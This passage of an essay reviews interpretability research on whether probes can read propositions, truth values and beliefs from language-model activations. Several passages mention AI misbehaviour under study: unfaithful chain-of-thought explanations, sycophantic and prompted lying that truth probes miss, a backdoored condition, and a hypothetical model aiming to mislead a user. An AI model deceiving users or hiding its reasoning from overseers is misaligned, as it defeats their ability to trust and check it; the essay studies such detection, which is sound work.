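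| Passages | Model's answers | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 / 0.78 | 0.26 / 0.78 |
| Templates, "opposite" | 0.07 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Stories, "opposite" | 0.04 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, "opposite" | 0.06 / 0.51 | 0.24 / 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, backdoor | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.68 |

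The instruction to answer the opposite ruined the model's answers but hardly affected the probes. The backdoor lowered the probes' scores, but most of what they decoded was still correct. These results depend on binding. When 50 random dimensions replaced the binding dimensions, the overlap on templates fell to 0.33, the score one would get by finding every word but assigning all six attributes to the same person.

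In a third test, passages stated the genders of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. The model's answers leaned towards the stereotype even when the passage contradicted it. The binding scores leaned the same way, though less. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects both how the model binds words and how it later answers. A decoded proposition can therefore misstate the passage for the same reason the answer does.

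These are the best results so far for reading something with the structure of a proposition out of a language model, but the researchers supply parts of that structure themselves. The probe never decodes the predicate. It outputs "WorksAs" because "nurse" is on the list of jobs, so if the model bound Greg to "nurse" because a story said he distrusts nurses, the probe would still output WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The binding score is also symmetric, so it can't distinguish "Greg trained Laura" from "Laura trained Greg". When a passage had three people, the scores did not clearly separate the second from the third.

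Binding in larger passages may also be more complex than one shared vector. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that models look up a bound word in several ways, including by its position and by its partner. On questions about which box the medicine was in, blocking the last token's access to the word "medicine" in layers 11 to 16 cut accuracy from 98 to 37 percent. Also blocking its access to the token after "medicine" cut accuracy to 6 percent. So the model uses information at those tokens to find the answer, but a probe for only one kind of link could miss some of it.

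The tests also don't separate what the passage asserts from what the model accepts. A model that follows the instruction to answer the opposite has to work out the right answer to avoid it, so its activations probably still represent the facts of the passage. For the BBC prompt, a similar probe might output CapitalOf(New York, France) just because the prompt links the two. The probe would need a further sign that this is only what the BBC supposedly said. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) looks for such a sign, an index of the setting in which an attribute holds, such as reality or a picture, separate from whose attribute it is. Such an index would make it possible to decode "according to the BBC", but a model could also track that an attribute is real within a story without believing the story.

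### A log of thoughts

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the project of decoding a system's attitudes to propositions. He contrasts it with conceptual interpretability, which finds only the concepts a system uses. If we know only that a system represents an earthquake, we can't tell whether it believes one has happened or is trying to cause one. He uses "attitude" in a generalized sense that includes map-like states and even a thermostat's goal, so the project can proceed without agreement on whether AI systems have minds.

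Chalmers proposes a long-term aim of "thought logging", a system that lists another system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the new goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that Paris is the capital or the moon is made of cheese, along with endless similar claims. Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes, or only the most important ones. More ambitious versions would add the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

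He thinks no current method comes close to this. Ordinary probes need a separate classifier for each proposition, so they can't reveal a thought that nobody anticipated. Training them also requires knowing which propositions are true, which is hard outside settings like board games. Probes apply to belief-like states but not obviously to goals. Propositional probes reduce the first problem by assembling propositions from parts, but they can use only the names and attributes on the researchers' lists.

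Sparse autoencoders don't need a list in advance, so they are better suited to an open-ended log. But the log would mostly contain concepts, and the set would be incomplete. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own units, and the bridge unit also responded to other bridges. Chalmers suggests combining autoencoders with a method for detecting binding, but stresses that this is far off.

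A chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering, consists of sentences and can mention goals and probabilities. In the best case, it would be a thought log that the model writes itself. Chalmers's main worry is that it is often unfaithful, since models give false accounts of why they reached an answer. It also leaves things out, and it is of little use for a system that doesn't reason this way. If the written reasoning is the only evidence of a model's beliefs, one also can't use it to check whether those beliefs conflict with what the model writes.

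### Whether networks compute with propositions

Thought logging assumes that a list of propositions is a good description of what goes on in a network. Suppose one network has stored that Paris is the capital of France, and infers that Paris or Lyon is the capital only when asked. Another has stored both facts separately. Their lists of beliefs would be the same, although the networks compute the second answer differently and could fail in different circumstances. Logging mechanisms, as Chalmers proposes, would record the difference, but then the mechanism explains it rather than the proposition.

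A model may also not store all the propositions about a story in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used stories in which objects move in and out of boxes. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B could not recover the contents of all the boxes from the residual stream at the final token. The model might spread this information over earlier tokens, where propositional probes would also look, or it might work out the contents of a box only when a question requires it. If it does the latter, then before the question no activation represents, for example, that the key is in the third box, even if the model will reliably answer that it is.

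Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) raise a more radical doubt in *How LLMs Might Think*. They argue that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association, as when the thought of salt brings pepper to mind. They distinguish inference from association by what can change the transition from one thought to the next. Reasons can change an inference, but only non-rational interventions can change an association, and they hold that language models' transitions respond only to non-rational interventions. Because associations can link single concepts, they think their view fits conceptual interpretability better than propositional interpretability, though it is compatible with both. The experiments on binding don't refute this view, because a strong link between "Greg" and "nurse" within one passage could itself be a kind of association.

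Chalmers replies to such objections that a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them. Human brains may not be built around them either, yet we could hardly explain each other's actions without referring to beliefs and desires. A full account of a network's computation might predict its outputs better than an account of its attitudes would, but people could not follow it, and it would leave out patterns that many different computations share. He regards the two kinds of explanation as compatible.

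This is a good defense of using propositions to describe a whole system. It does not establish that each proposition on the list corresponds to some activation pattern, as researchers assume when they read a single belief off a single vector. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) argues that if the best overall interpretation fixes what a system believes, there may not even be a unique list. Someone who claims that two states inside a model contradict each other therefore needs evidence about those states, as well as evidence that "it believes both" usefully summarizes the model's behavior.

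### A state about France or a mark on a sentence

Even a probe that detects something related to truth might be detecting either of two things. When a model processes "New York is the capital of France", it may have a state whose content is that New York is not the capital of France, or it may mark the sentence as false. Herrmann and Levinstein mean the second when they define an internal representation of truth as a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and helps determine the model's output.

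A teacher's cross next to a sentence in an exam is a tag of this kind. Someone who can't read French can learn from a cross that a French sentence is false, without learning anything about the sentence's subject. Whether the cross is correct depends on the world only through what the sentence means. A state with the content that Paris is the capital of France is directly about France and could exist without any sentence to mark. To get from a tag to a claim about France, the model would also have to represent what the tagged sentence means and combine that meaning with the tag.

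Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* how a tag could arise in a very small transformer. They trained it on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". The attributes in a sequence were either both correct or both random, so if the first was wrong, the second was random. The network first memorized the correct attribute of every subject. Much later it developed a direction that separated true from false.

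The mechanism compares the attribute that the network recalls with the one in front of it. Let x be the subject, y the attribute presented and g(x) the correct one. In a simplified version of the network, attention contributes

ζ = −α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y),

where e and u are vectors for subjects and attributes, g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y really belongs to, and the α's and β's are positive numbers. Suppose that these numbers are all 1 and the vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. For "France, Paris", the two e terms cancel and so do the two u terms, which leaves ζ = 0. For "France, Rome", nothing cancels, and ζ has length √4 = 2.

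The network then rescales every activation to the same length. If the activation also contains a part that is the same for every sentence, has length 1 and is perpendicular to ζ, rescaling leaves this part at length 1 after a true sentence but shrinks it to 1/√5, about 0.45, after a false one. A linear probe can therefore distinguish true sentences from false ones using only this constant part, which contains no information about France or Rome. Elsewhere in the activation, the false sentence leaves traces of both "Paris", which the network recalled, and "Rome", which it read.

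The network's use of the signal also suggests a tag. After a true first pair, the network gives more probability to what it has memorized about the second subject, even though Churchill's nationality has nothing to do with France. The signal works as a measure of how far to trust the text. Ravfogel and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3-8B, where the right answer to a question was about four and a half times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. Shifting the activations towards the "true" side tended to make the right answer more probable again. They do not expect a large model to use exactly the same mechanism, and in their small network "true" only means the attribute that most often follows a subject in training.

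Interventions could help distinguish a tag from a state about the world. If researchers changed a state that represents Paris as the capital of France into one that represents Lyon as the capital, the model should also change its answers about where the French president works and which city to fly to for an embassy appointment. Changing a tag should change how the model classifies one sentence, and perhaps how much it relies on the surrounding text, but the model should still give directions to embassies in Paris. Chalmers describes an experiment similar to the first case, in which editing GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also led it to recommend flying to Rome to see the tower. The edit was fragile, however, and when given "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

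The two readings have different consequences for conflict. Two states conflict directly if one has the content that Paris is the only capital of France and the other has the content that New York is the capital of France, because these contents can't both be true. Two tags conflict directly only if one marks a sentence as true and the other marks the same sentence, understood in the same way, as false. The tag "true" on "Paris is the capital of France" is compatible with the tag "false" on "New York is the capital of France". If a model tagged both sentences as true, the tags would be inconsistent only because of what the sentences mean and because France has one capital.

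In the BBC case, a "false" tag would conflict with the state behind the answer "New York" only if that state represented New York as the capital of France and the model understood the tagged sentence to mean the same thing. If the tag arose as it does in the small network, the probe's reading would show that the "Paris" the model recalled differs from the "New York" it read, but two cities can differ without contradicting each other. The recalled "Paris" would belong to a state that represents Paris as the capital of France only if the model also bound it to France, and a truth probe does not measure that binding.

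## What truth probes detect

A truth probe that scores well detects either truth or a property that correlates with truth in the test sentences. Researchers can label a sentence only if they know whether it is true, so they choose sentences that are easy to check and rarely disputed. As a result, most of the true sentences are also widely believed, common in textbooks and likely to appear in the model's training text. A probe for any of these properties would score almost as well as a probe for truth.

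Levinstein and Herrmann argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that mistaken labels can even favor the wrong property. If the person labeling the sentences shares a popular misconception and marks it as true, a probe for what people commonly believe will match that label, while a probe for truth will not. Varied sentences can rule out some of these alternative properties but not all of them, because nobody can label a truth that no one believes or can check.

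Researchers can, however, look for sentences that are true but lack one particular property the probe might be detecting instead of truth, or that are false but have it. Adding "not" to a sentence is an easy way to make some.

### Adding "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained some of the first truth probes on activations from Meta's OPT-6.7B. Their probes were small four-layer neural networks, and their data was 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". To check that a probe had found more than facts about one topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, where accuracy was fairly high.

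Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B. On scientific facts, probes trained only on other topics were right 81 to 83 percent of the time. But the statements contained almost no negations. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same method was right only 37 to 41 percent of the time, worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on every affirmative topic, including the scientific facts themselves, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

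The word "not" probably affected the probes' output, though not in the way that truth requires. If the probes had ignored "not" and responded only to whether the other words belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do, they would have misclassified a negated sentence whenever they classified the original correctly. Their accuracy on negated sentences would then have been about 18 percent, but it was between that and chance. This mishandling of negation is one reason why Herrmann and Levinstein later made accuracy only one of their four standards for belief.

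### Training without labels

Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs of sentences with opposite truth values, such as "Paris is in France" (x+) and "Paris is not in France" (x−). Training adjusts the probe p to minimize the average of

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

The first term is 0 if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by always returning 0.5, so the second term penalizes outputs near 0.5. Two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 are inconsistent and give 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0 + 0.01 = 0.01.

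As with a supervised probe, the outputs are not the model's degrees of confidence. Changing a probe's outputs from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers its loss from 0.16 to 0.0001, even if the model is undecided. The method also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because reversing all of a probe's outputs leaves the loss unchanged. Researchers have to decide that afterwards, so the lowest possible accuracy is 50 percent.

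Burns and colleagues often reached accuracy above 80 percent, slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. Accuracy was 62 percent for GPT-J, the only model they tested with the next-token design described earlier.

The formula rewards a probe for detecting any property that exactly one sentence of each pair has, whether or not that property is truth. The table shows the outputs of three probes, written as p(x+)/p(x−). The third probe detects a contrived property, being either an affirmative sentence about a European city or a negated sentence about a city elsewhere.

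| Pair | Truth | No "not" | Contrived property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is / is not in France | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| Lyon is / is not in Spain | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| Cairo is / is not in Egypt | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 |
| Tokyo is / is not in China | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 |
| Average loss | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
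| Accuracy | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Burns and colleagues tried to exclude the second probe. Before training, they subtracted the average affirmative activation from each affirmative activation and did the same for the negated ones, which removes any constant difference between the two groups. This does not exclude the third probe, because the property it detects is equally common in both groups.

Farquhar and colleagues showed that the problem is general. For any yes-or-no property of the question behind a pair, such as whether it concerns a European city, some assignment of outputs based on that property has the lowest possible loss. The probe can find the property only if the activations contain it in a usable form, and a contrived property may be hard to find there. But whether most people believe a statement also changes when "not" is added, and that is useful for a model to represent. *Truth-value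 judgment in language models* (2024) confirmed experimentally that unsupervised probes fail to reveal a model's knowledge when truth is not the most salient feature.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B. Their linear probes reached a loss of 0.002 to 0.004 but an accuracy of only 53 to 56 percent. The researchers also tried small neural networks as probes. At two of the three layers, these networks gave affirmative and negated sentences different average scores, so they had apparently detected the negation despite the subtraction.

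### Truth directions and interventions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler sentences and larger models. Their datasets covered the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and comparisons of numbers, along with negated or reversed versions. They built one kind of probe by subtracting the average activation of the false sentences from that of the true ones. With the four invented training activations from the first section, this gives (2.5, 1.5) − (0.5, 2) = (2, −0.5), which is close to the fitted direction (2, −1).

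In the larger models, probes often worked on sentences that had little in common with their training data. Probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their reversals were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, so they probably had not detected something specific to numbers.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes detect probable text instead of truth. For affirmative sentences about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For negated sentences the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the sentence false. A probe trained to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets of negated sentences. Truth probes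 did much better, so they can't be detecting only how probable the text is.

Marks and Tegmark next tested whether the model uses the direction. They asked LLaMA-2-13B to label statements about Spanish words as TRUE or FALSE, and shifted the activations at the end of each statement along the direction. The probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE has a different average for true and false statements, and they measured how much of this gap the shift covered. One direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, computed on affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Adding it to false statements covered 85 percent of the gap, and subtracting it from true statements covered 97 percent. A direction fitted by logistic regression to the same sentences covered only 33 and 52 percent, although it classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Two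 probes can therefore have similar accuracy while one direction affects the model's answers much more.

The direction for probable text also worked well, covering 70 and 54 percent. Truth and probability correlated at 0.95 on the Spanish statements, so this intervention could hardly distinguish them. Repeating it on the negated statements, where the correlation was −0.89, would be a better test. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple sentences don't distinguish truth from being "commonly believed" or "verifiable" either.

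### Two directions for one "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained in 2024 why a probe trained on affirmative sentences may fail on negated ones. They described an activation as roughly

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·s·t_P.

Here μ is an average activation, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose relation to truth depends on whether the sentence is negated.

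The product τ·s is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia". The second direction therefore indicates whether the city is in the country, even when the sentence is negated.

Among affirmative sentences, the true and false ones differ along t_G + t_P, so that is the direction a probe learns. Among negated sentences they differ along t_G − t_P. Whether the probe transfers depends on the dot product of the two,

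(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negated sentences. If they are equally long, it performs at chance on those sentences, and if t_P is longer, it ranks false ones above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences makes t_P cancel out of the difference between averages. That may be why Marks and Tegmark's probes generalized better after training on sentences and their negations.

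All three cases seem to occur inside a single model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative sentences about cities. They measured its AUROC, the share of true-false sentence pairs in which the true sentence gets the higher score. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. At layers 4 to 10, it was close to 0 for negated sentences, although it was already nearly perfect for affirmative ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and t_G for only 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 percent. In later layers, t_G accounted for the larger share, and the probe worked on both kinds of sentence.

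The model thus seems to represent the association between Paris and France first and process "not" in later layers. A probe on an early layer can be almost perfect on a test without negations and still detect only this association. This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed late layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and proposes that the language model matters more than the kind of probe. Marks and Tegmark's results on number comparisons fit this proposal. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false sentences separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70B version the direction was the same for both.

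### Sentences that are neither true nor false

A probe with two classes must label "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" true or false, although both names are invented. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to this and to the common assumptions that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned and that the signal is at the last token of a sentence.

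Each of three probes was trained to separate one class (true, false or neither) from the other two. The probes read every token, and their training favored the few tokens with the strongest signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", no signal for truth should appear before "Latvia". A final step turned the three scores into a set of labels designed to contain the correct label with a chosen probability. If the set contains both "true" and "false", the result is uncertain.

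Across 16 models and three topics (cities, medicines and definitions), this method classified sentences better than three two-class probes and transferred better to new topics. The two-class probes often confidently classified sentences with invented names as true or false. The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites, so an activation can be far from "true" without being close to "false". If the "false" in the opening BBC case came from a two-class probe, it could mean only that the activation did not look like that of a true sentence.

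However, the third class describes what the model knows, not a third truth value. A sentence's truth conditions don't depend on whether anyone knows if they hold. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead count a sentence as true if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, false if that knowledge gives its negation enough support, and neither otherwise. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it would count as neither for a model that had never encountered Bissau. Every training example of "neither" also contained invented names, so a detector of unfamiliar words might have done as well.

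Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, added sentences about well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. They trained a probe to separate true sentences from all others. Then they moved one kind of sentence into the "true" class, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted how many of its classifications changed. As a control, they did the same with random vectors. The table shows the share of classifications that changed across 16 models.

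| Topic | Invented names | Fiction | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 4.8% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Medicines | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Definitions | 40.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |

Fictional sentences were easy to include without affecting the rest because their activations formed a distant cluster. For cities, the average distance between true and fictional sentences was 2.28, compared with 0.58 between true sentences and those with invented names. Sentences such as "Dostab is a scencer" lay so close to real definitions that counting them as true made the boundary turn sharply. A third of the verdicts on definitions then changed from "true" to "not true".

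Dies and colleagues interpret this as instability in how models represent truth and compare the changes to withdrawn beliefs. But neither the models nor their activations changed. Similarly, redefining "capital city" to include large ports would move the boundary between capitals and other cities without changing anyone's mind about Paris. The experiment is better evidence of where unfamiliar sentences fall in the models' activation space, and of how much a "truth direction" depends on how researchers treat sentences that fit neither label.

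### False and impossible

"Lyon is the capital of France" is false but could have been true, whereas "Seven is an even number" is impossible. In the small model Gemma 3 4B, a truth probe did not place impossible statements beyond merely false ones at the false end of its scale. It separated impossible statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but impossible statements from merely false ones with an AUROC of only 0.20. A probe trained to detect impossibility separated impossible from merely false statements perfectly on topics it had not seen, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. The comparison used only 15 topics, each with one statement of every kind.

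*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) looks for a direction between each pair of four categories: probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. For each pair, it takes the difference between the activations at the final period, then tests that difference on other sets of sentences.

These directions bear on truth conditions more closely than a truth probe does. A truth probe concerns only whether a sentence fits the actual world, while an impossible sentence would be false however the world had been. Still, a model could detect impossibility from an odd combination of words, without considering any possibilities. In Gemma, the impossibility direction partly overlapped with one for nonsensical sentences, although the two remained distinguishable. When asked directly, Gemma also called 12 of the 15 merely false statements contradictions, so its answers don't reflect the difference between the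 two kinds of falsehood, even if its activations do.

### Longer calculations and other kinds of truth

Poulis and colleagues tested how general a truth direction is by increasing the number of steps needed to work out whether a sentence is true. Probes trained on single facts about cities also worked on negations and on two facts joined by "and", but they largely failed on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names.

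A probe trained on these counting sentences reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the model's activations still contained information about the answer. A probe trained on lists of only two cities reached just 0.57 on the same test. Similarly, probes worked on sums with one operation, but even those trained on two operations stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on sums with three. These models, which have at most nine billion parameters, therefore represent the truth of counting sentences at least partly differently from the truth of simple facts. The direction for simple facts also became almost perpendicular when the prompt first asked whether the sentence was correct.

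Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead. They trained separate probes on Llama-3.3-70B for definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe for any one of these also worked on the other four, so it ranked "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" above a falsehood about Frodo, even though Frodo never existed. The probes seem to detect whether a statement is correct by the standards of its subject more than whether it corresponds to the actual world.

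This is compatible with Dies and colleagues' finding that fiction lies far from ordinary truth. Ying and colleagues measured AUROC within each subject, and a probe can rank true claims above false ones within every subject even if no single boundary separates truth from falsehood across all of them. Suppose a probe gives true facts a score of 5 and false facts a score of 3, but gives true claims about Frodo a score of 1 and false ones a score of −1. The AUROC is perfect for both subjects, but the true claims about Frodo score lower than the false facts.

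The same probes did little better than chance, at about 0.55, on two kinds of lying: changing an answer to agree with a user, and being dishonest because the prompt called for it. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) that many probes fail on role-play, which resembles the second kind. But a single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that there are both general and specialized truth directions, and that training on one subject usually finds a mixture of the two.

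A probe trained on all the data might instead have found a disjunction of several kinds of correctness. If specialized directions each mark one kind, their sum could classify all the kinds without representing a property that the model itself uses. The steering results favor this explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting activations along specialized directions raised the probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones by an average of 0.05 on a logarithmic scale, while shifting them along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest the same explanation, but note that their test questions were all factual, which favored some of the specialized directions.

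A probe can also detect the reply a model is about to give instead of the judgment behind it. A model that judges a proposed answer correct says "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct and "no" when asked whether it is incorrect. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with the first question, on activations just before the model replied. The probe's AUROC was 0.815 on that question but 0.650 on the second.

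They repaired the probe by comparing activations for the same input under different instructions. Since the input stays the same, the differences should come mostly from how the model has to answer. Most of the differences lay along a few directions, typically about eight. The repaired probe uses (I − EEᵀ)w, where w is the original probe's direction and the columns of E are these few directions. This removes the part of w that lies along them. For example, if w were (2, 1) and the only such direction were (0, 1), the result would be (2, 0). The repaired probe reached 0.802 with the negated question, although the method had not used that question to find the directions. On whether a response is safe, the repair raised the score from 0.480 to 0.891.

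Shifting activations along the original probe's direction also made the model favor "correct" when it had to answer with "A" or "B", even when the letters were swapped. A direction that encoded only "say yes" would not do this. But with the letters swapped, the effect was much weaker, at 0.46 per unit compared with 2.39 for "yes" and "no". So the direction seems to encode some information about correctness, mixed with information about the required reply.

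### From a truth value to truth conditions

The best truth probes work on new topics, on negated sentences, and in cases where the true sentence is less probable than the false one. When shifting activations along the directions these probes find also changes the model's verdicts, we can reasonably conclude that the model distinguishes true from false simple sentences and uses the distinction. But a truth value contains much less information than truth conditions do. Like the teacher's cross in the earlier example, a probe's score doesn't show which fact the sentence's truth depends on.

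Testing whether a probe tracks truth conditions would require changing the facts. Researchers could train several copies of a model, each on texts that make a different city the capital of France. If "Lyon is the capital of France" gets a high score only in the copy whose texts make Lyon the capital, the score depends on the right fact. Logical combinations provide a weaker test. "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany" is false if either part is false, so a probe that gets such sentences right responds correctly to a change in either part. Probes trained on single facts pass this test for two cities, but most fail when the model has to count five.

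The Kraków example shows why a probe's accuracy is the wrong measure when looking for a model's mistakes. If the model hasn't learned that Poland moved its capital, a probe that reads the model's state correctly will still classify "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" as true. Someone with up-to-date labels would count this as the probe's error, although the mistake is the model's. Choosing the most accurate probe can therefore mean rejecting the one that would have revealed a misrepresentation. Herrmann and Levinstein propose first validating a method on sentences the model is probably right about, then using it to look for false beliefs. This is sensible, but it assumes that the probe detects the same property in both cases. The first set can hardly test that assumption, because what is true and what the model has learned are almost the same there.

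In the BBC case, it would help to test the negated sentence too. If the probe classified "New York is the capital of France" as false and "New York is not the capital of France" as true after the same prompt, oddness could not explain the first result, because both sentences contain the same odd pairing of city and country. Common opinion could still explain it, since hardly anyone thinks that New York is the capital of France.

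## From representation to belief

Suppose the state behind the answer "New York" passes every test so far. It represents the world and not just text, and its content is that New York is the capital of France. The model still might not believe this. It might only be supposing it, imagining it or representing it as the BBC's opinion.

*Are language models rational?* distinguishes beliefs from imaginings by their standard of correctness, which is truth for beliefs but not for imaginings. Someone who isn't the head chef at a French restaurant can imagine that they are without making a mistake, but they would be mistaken to believe it, even if the belief gave them more confidence in the kitchen.

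When a text reports someone's opinion, a language model processes a claim that it need not believe. Suppose a story says that Anna believes a cup is blue, although it is really red. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* examined how three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters keep believed and real values apart. The models seem to use one group of directions in activation space for the value itself (here, the color) and a separate mechanism to select whether to answer from the character's view or from reality. Swapping activations along directions found with questions about beliefs also changed the answers to questions about reality, moving them 87 to 95 percent of the way to the swapped-in value. So those directions do not seem to mark "blue" as merely Anna's opinion, and a probe that detected "blue" there would not show whether the model believes the cup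 is blue.

### Four standards for a belief

The usual ways of measuring belief rely on choices. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. A researcher can offer a model the same choice but can't pay it, and it may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs in the model's activations, to which researchers have much better access than to a human brain. They propose four standards that an internal state can meet to varying degrees. The better a state meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

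The first standard is accuracy. On subjects where we expect the model to be right, most of the decoded contents should be true, because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model succeeds. The test is a probe's score on settled facts, so it excludes sentences like "humans have free will". Herrmann and Levinstein chose truth as the requirement because it is easier to check and explains success better than the alternative they considered, which was that the contents be reasonable given the model's evidence. They considered this alternative because a model trained only on lies might reasonably believe them. Accuracy alone is too weak a requirement. The early truth probes that failed on negated sentences were accurate on their own test data but violated the second standard, coherence.

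A coherent set of contents is consistent, or nearly so, covers combinations of sentences as well as single ones, and doesn't change with the wording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading. Otherwise, there is no good answer to what the model believes about the cup's position. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe shouldn't classify both "even" and "odd" as true. A state can be coherent without being accurate. If it tracked what is true in some other possible world, its contents would be consistent, but many would be false.

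Uniformity requires that the same method of decoding work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Researchers need this because they want to read beliefs on subjects where they have no labels, so they train a probe on some topics and test it on others. Suppose true sentences about cities lay in one direction and true sentences about numbers in the opposite one. The model could use these states, and they could be accurate and coherent within each topic, but they would fail this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single representation of truth. Uniformity therefore seems to be more a requirement for measuring beliefs conveniently than for having them.

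The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a user who wants to save money asks which of two similar record players to buy, one for $50 or one for $75. An experimenter shifts the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false". If the model now recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, this is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. The test is harder to apply when we don't know the model's goals. A model with the goal of misleading the user would also need to represent which player was cheaper, but it would recommend the more expensive one.

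A state can be easy to decode without meeting this standard. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of a network contributed to a concept probe's score and which contributed to the output. Removing the parts that contributed only to the probe's score made the score collapse but rarely changed the output. Removing the parts that contributed only to the output changed the output every time and had little effect on the probe. Removing parts that contributed to both changed the output in 17 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the test.

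Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four standards with linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence for use. Coherence was only moderate. Training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across topics, as uniformity requires.

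The title refers to attention heads, the components in each layer that move information between tokens. Mendozza and Søgaard probed single heads as well as the residual stream and found the results for heads particularly encouraging. This may matter because a probe on the residual stream can combine information that the model itself never combines, while a probe on a single head is less able to do this.

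The results on accuracy and use are the strongest of the four. The result on uniformity is less conclusive, because a probe trained on many topics may find a sum of specialized directions, as Ying and colleagues' steering experiments suggested. Steering that changes behavior shows that a direction has effects, but not yet that they are the effects a belief would have.

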